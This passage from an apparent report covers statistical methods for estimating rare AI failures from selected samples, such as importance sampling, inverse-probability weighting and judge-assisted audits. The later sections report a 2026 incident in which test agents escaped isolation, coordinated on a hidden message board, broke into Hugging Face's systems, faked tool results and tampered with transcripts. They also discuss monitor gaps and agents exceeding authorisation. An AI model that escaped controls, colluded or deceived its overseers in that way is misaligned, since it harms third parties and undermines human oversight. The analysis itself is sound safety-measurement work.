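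Importance sampling can also miss failures that the modified model rarely produces. In the example with 500 answers, suppose half of the original model's failures are of a subtle kind that the modified model produces only once in 10,000 answers. About 95% of samples will contain none of these, and the estimate will be around half the true value. In the rest, a single subtle failure has a weight of 0.5 and raises the estimate to about ten times the true value. The method is still correct on average, but a tester will usually get an estimate that is too low.

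Judging errors limit how low a failure rate the method can measure. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 will look like 11 in 10,000, and reweighting won't correct this. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so an outside auditor can't use it on a closed model without the developer's help. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately causing severe failures can be dangerous even in a test. This objection doesn't apply to extrapolating from near misses.

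### From tested queries to unseen ones

Importance sampling measures the risk of one query at a time, and that risk depends heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. Rewording often changed the failure probability by several powers of ten. The highest of 25 estimates is likely to be too high (the winner's curse), but fresh samples confirmed that the differences were real. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request 100 times under ordinary sampling, 11% of the original requests produced at least one harmful answer, compared with 61% of their riskiest rewrites.

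They then used the estimates to forecast the risk of unseen queries. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of tested queries with a failure probability of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n.$$

For example, if 3 of 2,300 tested queries fail more than 10% of the time, a set of 1,000 new queries has about a 73% chance of including at least one that does. Angell and colleagues estimated $F$ from 30% of the rewrites and found that the forecasts closely matched the other 70%.

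This was an easier test than forecasting a large deployment. They split the rewrites at random, so nearly every request must have had versions in both parts, and the forecast was never tested on a new kind of request. They also took $F$ directly from the tested queries, without fitting an extreme value distribution, so above the highest probability in the test, $F$ equals 1 and the forecast risk is zero, however large $n$ is. Predicting anything worse than the test contained requires an assumption about the tail, such as the straight line that Jones and colleagues used. The two methods work well together, because importance sampling can estimate the elicitation probabilities needed for the line, and it takes much less compute than repeated sampling.

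Researchers can also reach rare outputs without steering. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. Their method repeatedly cuts a story, lets the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects the result by a rule that favours difficult text. They run this with several strengths of preference, then reweight the combined results to get the probability that the original model writes such text.

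For even rarer events, a search may find nothing. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies how often random inputs make a small model choose a particular next token, with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Importance sampling over inputs often finds no input that produces the token, so it returns an estimate of zero. Methods that search the model's activations avoid this, but they require assumptions about how those activations vary.

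The best estimate depends on how serious each kind of error is. When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat the strongest alternative on two of three models and nearly tied on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the alternative could do better because it tends to overestimate. A developer deciding whether to release a system might prefer overestimates, but an auditor with little time to investigate false alarms might not.

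## Sampling designs that allow selection to be corrected

Importance sampling can correct for its own bias because the tester knows how much more often the modified model writes each output than the original model does. An audit can make the same kind of correction if every output has a known probability of selection above zero. A suspicious output may be a hundred times as likely to be selected as an ordinary one. *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms* (Leipus, 2026) explains that unequal probabilities don't prevent valid estimates, but that a platform that reviews only its highest-risk items no longer has a probability sample.

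### Weighting by the inverse probability

Let $y_i$ be 1 if output $i$ fails and 0 otherwise, let $s_i$ be 1 if a reviewer sees it and 0 otherwise, and let $\pi_i$ be its inclusion probability. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator of the number of failures among $N$ outputs is

$$\hat F = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{s_i}{\pi_i}\, y_i.$$

A failure that had a 1% chance of review counts as 100 failures, since about 99 others like it went unread. The only random quantity is $s_i$, and its expected value is $\pi_i$, so

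$$E[\hat F] = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{E[s_i]}{\pi_i}\, y_i = \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i.$$

If every output has a known, nonzero chance of being audited, weighting each audited output by the inverse of that chance gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. This holds however good or bad the detector that set the probabilities is, and even if failures cluster or depend on each other. The recall correction for unflagged outputs is a special case, with a weight of 1 for flagged outputs and about 33 for the rest. The method is called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator after a 1952 paper, although *Estimating the Missing Mass, Partition Function or Evidence* (2026) points out that the early papers already took the weighting for granted.

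Dividing $\hat F$ by $N$ gives the failure rate. The normalised version, named after Hájek, divides by the sum of the weights instead:

$$\hat p = \frac{\sum_i s_i y_i/\pi_i}{\sum_i s_i/\pi_i}.$$

The two versions can differ when the number of reviews is random. If a team gives each of 100,000 outputs an independent 1% chance of review, it expects 1,000 reviews but might get 1,040. If every output fails, the first version then estimates a failure rate of 104%, and the normalised version estimates 100%. The normalised version has a small bias, which disappears as the sample grows.

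A team can also fix the number of reviews. Skalnes and Oberst (2026), in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, study a design that redraws the sample until it has exactly the planned size, with the starting probabilities adjusted so that each output keeps its intended chance of selection. They prove that in large samples the resulting estimate never has a higher variance than one from independent draws.

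### One top output and one random output

Top-of-window selection needs only one extra review per window to give a usable estimate. In each window of 100, the reviewer reads the highest-scoring output and one picked at random from the other 99. The top output has an inclusion probability of 1 and each of the others has 1/99, so the estimated number of failures in the window is

$$y_{\text{top}} + 99\,y_{\text{random}}.$$

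The weights in each window add up to exactly 100, so the normalised version gives the same answer.

For example, suppose that 300 of the top outputs from 1,000 windows fail, as do 198 (0.2%) of the other 99,000 outputs. The true failure rate is 498 in 100,000, or about 0.5%. The reviewer reads 2,000 outputs and finds about 302 failures, 300 among the top outputs and two among the random picks. The unweighted failure rate is 15%, about 30 times the true rate. Weighting each random pick by 99 gives $300 + 99 \times 2 = 498$ failures, which matches the true total.

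A single audit can still be far off, because the standard error of the estimate for the rest is $99 \times \sqrt{1{,}000 \times 0.002 \times 0.998} \approx 140$, or about 70% of the quantity being estimated.

| Failures among the 1,000 random picks | Chance of this result | Estimated failures among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 0 |
| 1 | 27% | 99 |
| 2 | 27% | 198 |
| 3 | 18% | 297 |
| 4 or more | 14% | 396 or more |

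When the sample contains no failures, the usual formula also gives a standard error of zero. This is badly misleading, because an exact 95% upper limit is about 300 failures among the rest.

Reading 2,000 outputs chosen completely at random would give a slightly less precise estimate of the total, with a standard error of about 156, and would find only about 10 failures instead of 302. A team that wants both to find failures and to estimate how common they are therefore loses nothing here by reading the top outputs.

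More random reviews reduce the error, but slowly. With $r$ random picks per window, each failure found among them counts as $99/r$ failures, and the standard error is about $\sqrt{198\,(99/r - 1)}$.

| Random picks per window | Total reviews | Expected random hits | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2 | 139 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 8 | 69 |
| 10 | 11,000 | 20 | 42 |
| 20 | 21,000 | 40 | 28 |

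Using the scores again takes fewer reviews. In each window, the reviewer can pick one output at random from the nine next-highest-scoring outputs and one from the lowest 90, with weights of 9 and 90. If 150 of the 198 remaining failures are in those groups of nine, the standard error is about 74, compared with 98 for two random picks from all 99 and 80 for three.

If windows vary in size, each random pick's weight is its window's size minus one. The audited system must not be able to predict the random picks, as in a sealed audit, and reviewers should judge both outputs from a window without knowing which one the detector chose.

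### Auditing mostly high scores

Including some low-scoring outputs doesn't help much if the team then takes a plain average of the audit results. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a counterexample. In it, a company wants to know how well a customer-service system performs. An automated judge gives each conversation a score $F$, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a human audit reveals the true quality $Y$ on the same scale. The company audits every conversation that scores above 0.5 and a small share of the others.

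In one version of the example, the judge is perfect and $Y = F$. In another, it has everything backwards and $Y = 1 - F$. The true average quality is 0.5 in both, but the average among audited conversations moves away from it as the company audits fewer low scores:

| Share of low-scoring conversations audited | Audited average if $Y = F$ | Audited average if $Y = 1 - F$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
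| 50% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 1% | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The direction of the error depends on how scores relate to quality, which the company is running the audits to find out. Weighting corrects the error in both versions. If the company audits 10% of the low-scoring conversations and counts each audited one ten times, both averages return to 0.5.

The same mistake can make a company choose the worse of two systems. Ao and colleagues compare the system with $Y = F$ to one whose quality is 1 when the score is low and $1 - F$ when it is high. The second system is better, with an average quality of 0.625. But if the company audits 10% of the low-scoring outputs, the plain averages are 0.70 for the first system and 0.32 for the second, and more audits only make the company more confident in the wrong choice.

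Dropping the human audits and relying on judge scores alone doesn't solve the problem. Ao and colleagues also construct two systems whose judge scores have exactly the same distribution but whose true averages are 0.6 and 0.4, so no number of scores could show which system is better. A judge that gets everything backwards is unrealistic, but a milder bias could still reverse the ranking of two similar systems.

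### Measuring rule-breaking content at Pinterest

Pinterest's daily estimate of the share of views that go to rule-breaking content, which Dobi and colleagues describe, uses weighting on a large scale. If item $j$ has $C_j$ views and a risk score $s_j$ from an existing safety model, its sampling weight is

$$w_j = C_j^{\nu}\,(s_j^{\gamma} + \epsilon),$$

and the chance that a single draw picks it is $p_j = w_j/\sum_k w_k$. The exponents $\nu$ and $\gamma$ control how strongly views and risk affect the draw, and the small constant $\epsilon$ keeps every item in play. With $Y_j = 1$ for a violation, the estimate from a day's draws is

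$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum C_j Y_j / p_j}{\sum C_j / p_j},$$

where both sums run over the draws. In production, $\nu$ and $\gamma$ are both 1. The views then cancel, and each draw counts in proportion to $1/(s_j+\epsilon)$. A violation with a risk score of 0.1 therefore counts about eight times as much as one with a score of 0.8.

For the same number of labels, drawing by risk as well as views gave samples with 6 to 11 times as many violations in the three policy areas reported. Actual violation rates are confidential, so the tests of accuracy use simulated data, with 10,000 draws from a population where about 0.5% of views go to violations. Dobi and colleagues varied the exponent $\gamma$ and also calculated the effective sample size, a standard measure of how unequal the weights are:

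| Exponent on risk ($\gamma$) | Width of the 95% interval, relative to $\gamma = 1$ | Effective sample size, as a share of draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.85 | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 43% |
| 2 | about 0.85 | 8% |
| 4 | 2.9 | about 1% |

At $\gamma = 4$, a fifth of the sampled items are violations, but the estimate is worse than if the draw had ignored risk, because a few low-risk items with very large weights dominate it.

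The effective sample size (ESS) is a poor guide to precision for moderate exponents. Dobi and colleagues suggest planning with a half-width of about $1.96\sqrt{\theta/\text{ESS}}$. By that formula, the interval at $\gamma = 1$ should be about 1.5 times as wide as at $\gamma = 0$, but in the simulation it was 46% narrower. The formula ignores the fact that violations tend to have high risk scores and thus small weights. The paper does advise teams to monitor the number of violations in the sample too.

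An outdated risk model reduces precision much more than accuracy. In the simulation, making the scores worse at separating violations from other content widened the interval by up to 63%, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value.

### Errors in the labels

A language model, not a person, labels the sampled items at Pinterest. Compared with a process using only human reviewers, this cuts costs by a factor of more than 10 and the time needed for labelling by a factor of about 15. But the model's mistakes remain after reweighting, as a judge's do in importance sampling. If the model recognises a share $r$ of violations and wrongly flags a share $f$ of acceptable content, the measured rate is

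$$\theta_L = r\theta + f(1-\theta).$$

When violations are rare, false alarms distort the measured rate most. If the true rate is 0.1%, $r$ is 90% and $f$ is 0.1%, the measured rate is 0.19%, nearly twice the true rate. Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, $\theta = (\theta_L - f)/(r - f)$, which recovers the true rate of 0.1%.

The correction requires a very accurate value of $f$. Even after people check 10,000 acceptable items, the uncertainty in $f$ alone gives the corrected rate a standard error of about 0.035 percentage points, a third of the rate. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure and applies the correction only if $f$ exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate or the model's disagreement with human reviewers becomes too large.

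The system has two main checks on the labels. Before a new metric launches, the model must perform well enough on a set of items labelled by policy experts. After launch, people also review a random subset of the daily sample, drawn with the same known probabilities. This random review is essential because the model may make more mistakes on risky or popular content, so a convenience sample would give the wrong error rates.

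The published comparison with human reviewers suggests that the expert-labelled set may be very different from ordinary traffic, presumably because it contains many more borderline cases. In one policy area, a majority vote of three model calls had a false-alarm rate 2.7 percentage points below that of a single human reviewer, so the reviewer's rate was at least 2.7%. If a labeller had that rate on ordinary content with 0.1% violations, more than 95% of the violations it flagged would be false alarms.

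### Cheap labels for everything, human labels for a few

A team that can afford to run a model judge on every output can use human reviews to measure the judge's error. This is prediction-powered inference. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimator in a form with an adjustable weight $\lambda$. If $g$ is the judge's label and $y$ the human one, then

$$\hat\theta = \lambda\,\bar g_{\text{all}} + \overline{(y - \lambda g)}_{\text{reviewed}}.$$

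The estimate is the sum of two terms. The first is $\lambda$ times the judge's average score over a large set of outputs that people haven't reviewed, and the second is a correction computed from a random sample that people have reviewed. The judge's bias cancels for any fixed $\lambda$ because the correction subtracts, on average, exactly what the first term added.

Suppose 2% of outputs fail, and the judge catches 80% of them. It also wrongly flags good outputs that make up 1.4% of all outputs, so it flags 3% in total. In a random sample of 1,000 outputs reviewed by humans, the judge's failure rate is about one percentage point higher than the human one, and with $\lambda = 1$ the estimate is $3\% - 1\% = 2\%$.

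With a judge this poor, using its labels at full weight barely helps, giving a standard error of 0.42 points compared with 0.44 for the 1,000 human reviews alone. The best weight is $\lambda = \mathrm{Cov}(y,g)/\mathrm{Var}(g)$, about 0.53 here, which reduces the standard error to 0.34 points. If the judge has labelled far more outputs than people have, this weight multiplies the variance of the human-only estimate by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. Here $\rho$ is 0.65, so 1,000 human reviews combined with the judge's labels are about as precise as 1,700 human reviews alone. A useful reduction in the number of human reviews requires a much better judge, and for rare failures even a few false flags lower the correlation considerably.

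The human reviews should come from the same period as the outputs. *Semi-Automated Estimation of Weighted Rates for E-commerce Catalog Quality Monitoring* (Sadinle, Bouyarmane and colleagues) describes a method for Amazon product listings that needs audits only at the start of each cycle. People audit a sample to measure how often a classifier catches defects and how often it raises false alarms. For the rest of the cycle, the method uses those two rates in the Rogan–Gladen formula to correct the classifier's counts.

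This works only if both rates stay the same. If the judge in the example starts to flag one more good output in a hundred, perhaps because the product has a new writing style, its reported failure rate rises from 3% to 4%. The old correction then gives an estimate of 3.2%, although the true rate is still 2%. Fresh human reviews would reveal the change in the judge.

### Where to spend the reviews

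Unequal probabilities and a model judge also work together. The combined estimate is the judge's average plus the weighted average of its errors:

$$\hat\theta = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[g_i + \frac{s_i}{\pi_i}(y_i - g_i)\right].$$

Skalnes and Oberst trace this formula to survey research from the 1970s and note that researchers in causal inference and machine learning later arrived at it independently.

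To choose the probabilities, let $v_i$ be the expected squared error of the judge on output $i$. Apart from a constant, the variance depends on $\sum v_i/\pi_i$. For a fixed expected number of reviews, this sum is smallest when $v_i/\pi_i^2$ is the same for every output, which means

$$\pi_i \propto \sqrt{v_i}.$$

Ao and colleagues prove a version of this rule that sets a minimum review probability for every output. Without a judge, $v_i$ is the chance that the output fails, so an output that is four times as likely to fail should have twice the chance of review.

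If a judge's score $p$ is an accurate probability of failure, then $v_i = p(1-p)$, which is largest when $p$ is one half. An output with a score of 50% should be about five times as likely to be sent to a reviewer as one with a score of 1% or 99%. Outputs with scores near 100% are the best place to find failures, but reviewing them adds little to an estimate that already includes the judge's scores.

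*The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026) concentrates its reviews on uncertain cases in a similar way. It used several model votes to label passages from company filings, then sampled 800 of the 26,079 passages for an audit. The sample included 200 of the 447 passages labelled negative despite at least one positive vote, but only 250 of the 2,929 labelled positive. The remaining 350 reviews covered the other 22,703 passages, so each represents about 65 passages on average. The exact weights vary because the audit sampled at random within 150 smaller groups, and it recorded each group's inclusion probability.

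In simulations by Ao and colleagues, setting audit probabilities by the judge's estimated errors cut the total cost of finding the best system by 48% to 50%, compared with auditing all outputs at the same rate. The saving was smaller in a test with two kinds of output. The variance of the judge's error was 0.25 for the first kind and 0.05 for the second, so the rule audits the first at $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$ times the rate of the second. This saved 21% when the variances were known and 8% when they had to be estimated. The simulated savings are rough, because they come from a few dozen runs at most and the variance formula predicts only about a 13% reduction in variance for the same number of audits.

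Sampling based on bad guesses about where the judge fails can give a worse estimate than uniform sampling. *The Delegation Blind Spot* (2026) simulated a change in outcomes that left the visible data unchanged. With about 100 audits from 4,000 records, a rule that followed past errors had a typical error of 0.066, compared with 0.058 for uniform sampling. Its 95% intervals contained the true value only 88.9% of the time, compared with 93.9% under uniform sampling. The simulated change was deliberately severe, but a new model version could plausibly fail in places where the old one didn't.

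One way to limit the weight of any single output is to mix the targeted draw with a uniform one. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which estimates very low failure rates, calls this defensive sampling. If a tenth of the draws come from the original distribution, no output can have more than ten times the weight it would have in a plain random sample.

The team can also update the selection probabilities as results come in. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) shows that each audit still gives an unbiased observation as long as the auditor sets the probabilities for the next draw using only earlier results. The paper's confidence intervals remain valid after every audit, but narrowing them can take many reviews. On a dataset from Kenya, estimating the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points took 4,154 reviews, about one record in eight. A random sample of a size fixed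 in advance would need at most about 2,500 reviews for the same margin.

### What weighting cannot repair

Weighting can't correct for outputs that had no chance of review. If a team never reviews conversations in languages its staff can't read, its estimate describes only the other conversations. *ASSERT* (2026), a system that generates test conversations and scores the results, has the same limit, because situations that its test design never produces can't affect the reported failure rate, however many tests it runs.

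Unlogged outputs have no chance of review either, and they are easier to overlook. An agent that crashes may leave no transcript. If 2% of runs leave none and 0.5% of the logged runs fail, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 2.5%, depending on how many of the missing runs failed. A count of runs from a separate source, such as billing records, would at least show how many are missing.

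Weighting does not correct wrong labels. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026), a companion paper on the Pinterest system, treats the model's labels as correct when it tests a cheaper way to measure violations. Any error in those labels affects both methods, so their agreement is not evidence that the labels are right.

Reviewers who miss failures need larger samples. To rule out a failure rate of 5% with 95% confidence, a perfect reviewer must read 59 random outputs without finding a failure. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* calculates that the sample must grow to about 75 for reviewers who notice 80% of failures, and to about 120 for a scanner that detects half. This calculation requires knowing what share of failures the reviewer or scanner misses.

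Very large weights leave the estimate unbiased but can make it too variable to be useful. Suppose a service produces 10,000 outputs a day, and for 30 days a reviewer reads the top output and one random output from the rest. If 0.2% of the rest fail, there are about 600 such failures in the month. In 94% of months, the random picks will include none of them, and the estimate for the rest will be zero. In nearly all other months, the picks will include exactly one, which will count as 9,999 failures. The estimate is correct on average over many months, but it is never close to 600 in any single month.

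Small audits of model judges have the same problem. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) checked three judges that look for particular kinds of unwanted agent behaviour. For each judge, a human who couldn't see its verdicts reviewed ten transcripts: four it had flagged, three it hadn't and three borderline cases. The paper weighted the results to represent all the transcripts, so one miss among a judge's three unflagged transcripts would count as a miss in a third of the whole unflagged group. Capping such a weight would stabilise the estimate but bring back some of the selection bias, so it is better to review more outputs from the groups with the largest weights.

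## Reporting how outputs were selected

Readers can allow for selection only if they know what rule picked the outputs and how many it picked from. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports both in unusual detail. It concerns a July 2026 incident described in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying transcripts of the agents' runs.

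### Two searches for the same agents

OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone, but many found a shared message board and used it to cooperate. The first batch of about 285 transcripts that METR received came from a search for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's domain.

METR then checked how much of the attack these transcripts covered. It took 100 random messages from the board, leaving out files, and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and METR could trace only three of them to the 285 transcripts. OpenAI searched more closely and traced six. Since 15 messages are too few for a good estimate, OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. This search probably missed some matches, and METR puts the share at roughly 30%. The transcripts had been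 selected by searching for signs of the attack, but they still lacked most of its messages.

For METR's third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule to select transcripts. It searched two models' test runs from July 7 to 13 for the message board's address and supplied the 1,196 transcripts that matched. An unreleased research model produced 1,074 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol produced 122.

The second rule is also better for measuring how many agents joined the attack, because it doesn't refer to the attack. If transcripts were chosen for mentioning Hugging Face, nearly every agent would seem to have taken part.

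The two sets together contain about 1,300 different transcripts, which implies that the second search missed roughly 100 of the first 285. So even the broader rule didn't find every agent that showed signs of intrusion.

### Checking the second set

METR repeated its check on the combined set. It drew 100 new random messages from July 7 to 13, and an AI agent searched the transcripts for where each one was written. The search found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for six more, but could not trace the last one. Most of those six came from a period missing from the author's transcript. METR concludes that the agents in its dataset produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts record a bit over 90% of it.

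This is an efficient way to estimate what a selector missed. The board is a separate record of the agents' activity, so METR could test the transcript search without reading the thousands of transcripts it had left out. But the sample is small. With 99 authors found for 100 messages, the exact 95% interval is 94.6% to almost 100%, so "well over 95%" is a reasonable best guess but not a guaranteed minimum. For the 93 exact actions, the interval is 86% to 97%.

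The check measures the share of messages, which can differ greatly from the share of agents. If the search had missed 100 agents that each posted once, they would make up about 0.2% of the board's roughly 63,000 non-file messages but nearly 8% of the agents. Such agents would also be easy to miss, because a single gap in the transcript could remove the only mention of the board.

Agents also communicated outside the main board. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the same software system, but METR didn't examine this estimate carefully. METR scanned its transcripts for messages sent outside that system and concluded that they were a small minority. However, nearly all of these transcripts came from agents that had used the main board, so the scan would have missed most agents that communicated only elsewhere.

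Most of the transcripts lack a small part of the agent's activity, often because its software environment was reset, and an unknown share end too early. These gaps may not be random, since METR saw weak evidence that some resets resulted from agents' tampering. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain tool results that an agent faked. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious tests. But the classifier that found them missed some fakes that METR knew about from other work, so METR expects the true share to be somewhat higher.

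### What "700 of 1,200" means

METR reports that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The resulting share, 58%, applies only to agents that used the board, not to all of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched in these tests.

| Group of agents | Size of group | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| On the board for at least four hours before the attack | 533 | Over 90% |
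| Used the board at any time in the period | About 1,200 | About 58% |
| Launched in the tests | Tens of thousands | At most about 3.5% |

The last figure assumes that OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents and that almost no agent outside METR's dataset took part. It is low partly because most agents never used the board. According to METR, the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had an impossible task, so a test with fewer faulty tasks might have produced a much lower share.

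The agents' task in the tests was to hack software, and OpenAI had disabled safeguards that it uses in its commercial products, as Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. So none of these figures is an estimate of how often the models would attack someone in ordinary use.

An ordinary margin of error, about 2.8 percentage points either way for 1,200 independent agents, would also be misleading because these agents did not act independently. They read each other's messages and gave each other assignments, so one discovery could bring in hundreds of them. A second incident with the same models might have ended with almost no agents attacking anyone, or nearly all of them.

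A language model classified the transcripts to produce the figure of 700, so the figure also depends on the model's errors. If the model correctly flagged 90% of the participants and wrongly flagged 5% of the other agents, the count would be 700 when the true number was about 750.

OpenAI also chose the dates. The agreed period was June 26 to July 13, but nearly all the transcripts METR reviewed are from July 7 or later. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* criticises the narrow scope because the incident lasted about two months. METR says the date limit excluded, among other things, unauthorised message boards that agents had used in training since May and further intrusions into OpenAI's systems after July 13. The investigation therefore can't show whether the behaviour in that week was typical of the models.

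### AI agents chose what people read

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so METR used agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. It ran twelve sweeps of the full dataset, each looking for one kind of behaviour. In each stretch of transcript, the model listed the most relevant entries and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, looked more closely at some transcripts, and wrote up the most noteworthy examples. The researchers read many board messages themselves, but an agent had usually picked out the parts of transcripts they read.

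METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 of them in the public version, which added another round of selection. METR paraphrased some of the others. The published passages show some of the ways the agents reasoned, but not how common each was.

The AI analysis was also unreliable. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt calling it often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. METR's Hjalmar Wijk described it to The Indian Express as "very credulous". In one case, an attacking agent submitted malicious code with a harmless-looking description, and the analysis agent didn't make clear that the description was deceptive. The same model may repeat such errors when it checks its own work. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in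 the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled the investigators.

These weaknesses matter most when a search finds little. A search for agents that considered alerting a human produced ten hits, of which only three to six were real (a precision of 30% to 60%), and none of those agents raised an alarm. The search's recall is unknown, so METR's finding that agents very rarely thought of alerting anyone depends on how well the model detects such thoughts. METR similarly warns that its searches for attempts to deceive humans could have missed clearer cases if there were only a few.

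The definition given to a classifier can change the result as much as the classifier's errors do. One sweep found that at least 20% of agents had expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also counted some other ways of tampering with the scoring.

METR charted what the agents worked on using a fixed quota of messages from each stretch of transcript. GPT-5.6 Sol picked the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read. A stretch with 50 important written messages could therefore contribute no more of them than a stretch with five. The collection contained about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages, many more than were on the board, probably because it included many failed attempts to post. METR considers it reasonably representative of the board's traffic,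 but the charts are better evidence of large shifts in activity than of exact shares.

### What developers disclose about their monitoring

Developers also monitor their own agents, and their published results need the same kind of information. IT Brief UK summarises a disclosure by OpenAI, which monitored tens of millions of runs of its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. Many of the moderate alerts came from OpenAI's own red-teaming, and OpenAI passed them to its safety and security teams for review.

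If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million and each conversation is one run, at most one run in 20,000 triggered a moderate alert. The rate of real misbehaviour could be lower, because the alerts include staged attacks, or higher, because the monitor may miss failures.

OpenAI also says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, which is some evidence about how often it misses things. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports. If there were 3, a monitor with a recall of only 37% would still have a 5% chance of catching them all. With 10 reports the corresponding recall is 74%, and with 50 it is 94%. These figures also assume that the reported cases are typical. Employees are most likely to report behaviour that is easy to notice, and the monitor may be much worse at finding the behaviour they overlook.

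A random check of unflagged runs would avoid that problem but would be far too large at this scale. To rule out more than one missed failure per 100,000 runs with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 random unflagged runs and find no failures. Even then, 20 million runs could contain almost 200 missed failures. Red-teaming takes less work but has the same limits as planted failures. A developer can publish how many staged attacks it ran and how many the monitor caught.

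Using several monitors provides another check. In the comments on a forum copy of OpenAI's post *How we monitor internal coding agents*, someone replying for the company writes that OpenAI monitors every run several times with different monitors, including older models. A run that one monitor correctly flags and another doesn't is a miss for the second monitor, so reporting a count of these runs would give readers a minimum number of misses for each monitor.

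Other disclosures describe individual cases. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* quotes two system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's behaviour and risks. In its card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports "rare instances" of attempts to get around restrictions. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI mentions cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded the user's authorisation in order to keep a task running. Both companies found such cases by monitoring internal traffic. Users can learn from these examples what can happen, but not how often, since "rare" could mean one run in a thousand or one in a million. Independent researchers can't work out the rate because the traffic is private.

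Incident counts are hard to compare for the same reason. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. A company that monitors its agents more closely tends to find more incidents, so it may look worse than one with the same failure rate and weaker monitoring.

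Some runs may have no monitor. Metz and Stone report that the models in the July incident ran without the systems that automatically review and block risky activity. An estimate of those systems' accuracy would not describe such runs. A cybersecurity tool did alert OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), but OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. A count of alerts is therefore more useful alongside the number that people read and followed up.

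OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* argues that the guardrails it uses in production would have flagged the incident as unsafe. Even if this is right, detecting an incident that involved 700 agents is much easier than detecting one misbehaving agent. If a monitor had only a 1% chance of flagging each agent, and these chances were independent, it would have a 99.9% chance of flagging at least one of the 700. To judge whether the guardrails would catch a single agent, readers need to know what share of individual transcripts the guardrails flag.

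### Two papers that describe their samples

Two papers from 2026 show how to report small, deliberately uneven samples. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a detector for outputs in which a model gets stuck repeating itself. To test it, they chose 81 outputs, including both kinds of loop it detects and outputs it did not flag. Reviewers judged the texts without seeing the detector's results. The first two judgments agreed on 69 outputs, and a third judgment settled the other 12.

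The reviewers found repetition in 44 of the outputs. The detector had flagged 36 of these and five others, giving it a precision of 88% and a recall of 82%. Lazaridis and colleagues warn that these are "audit-sample metrics, not population prevalence estimates", because the detector's verdicts influenced the choice of sample.

The warning is important because the detector had flagged 51% of the audited outputs, but only 12% (46 of 384) of the unedited models' outputs in a separate test. Reviewers found repetition in eight of the 40 unflagged outputs in the audit. If the same share of unflagged outputs in the separate test had repetition, the detector would have found about 40 real cases and missed about 68, a recall of 37%. The actual recall may well be higher, because the audit deliberately included unflagged outputs that had run up to the length limit, and its reviewers counted some broader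 kinds of repetition. But the calculation shows why the audit's 82% recall shouldn't be applied to another set of outputs. The main text reports the 82% and calls the sample stratified, but the full warning is in an appendix and would be safer next to the numbers.

Lazaridis and colleagues also report what they excluded. In one analysis of the largest model, they left out two of eight outputs because the loops didn't recur when they ran the model with different software. They decided this before calculating any of the scores being analysed, so the scores couldn't influence the decision.

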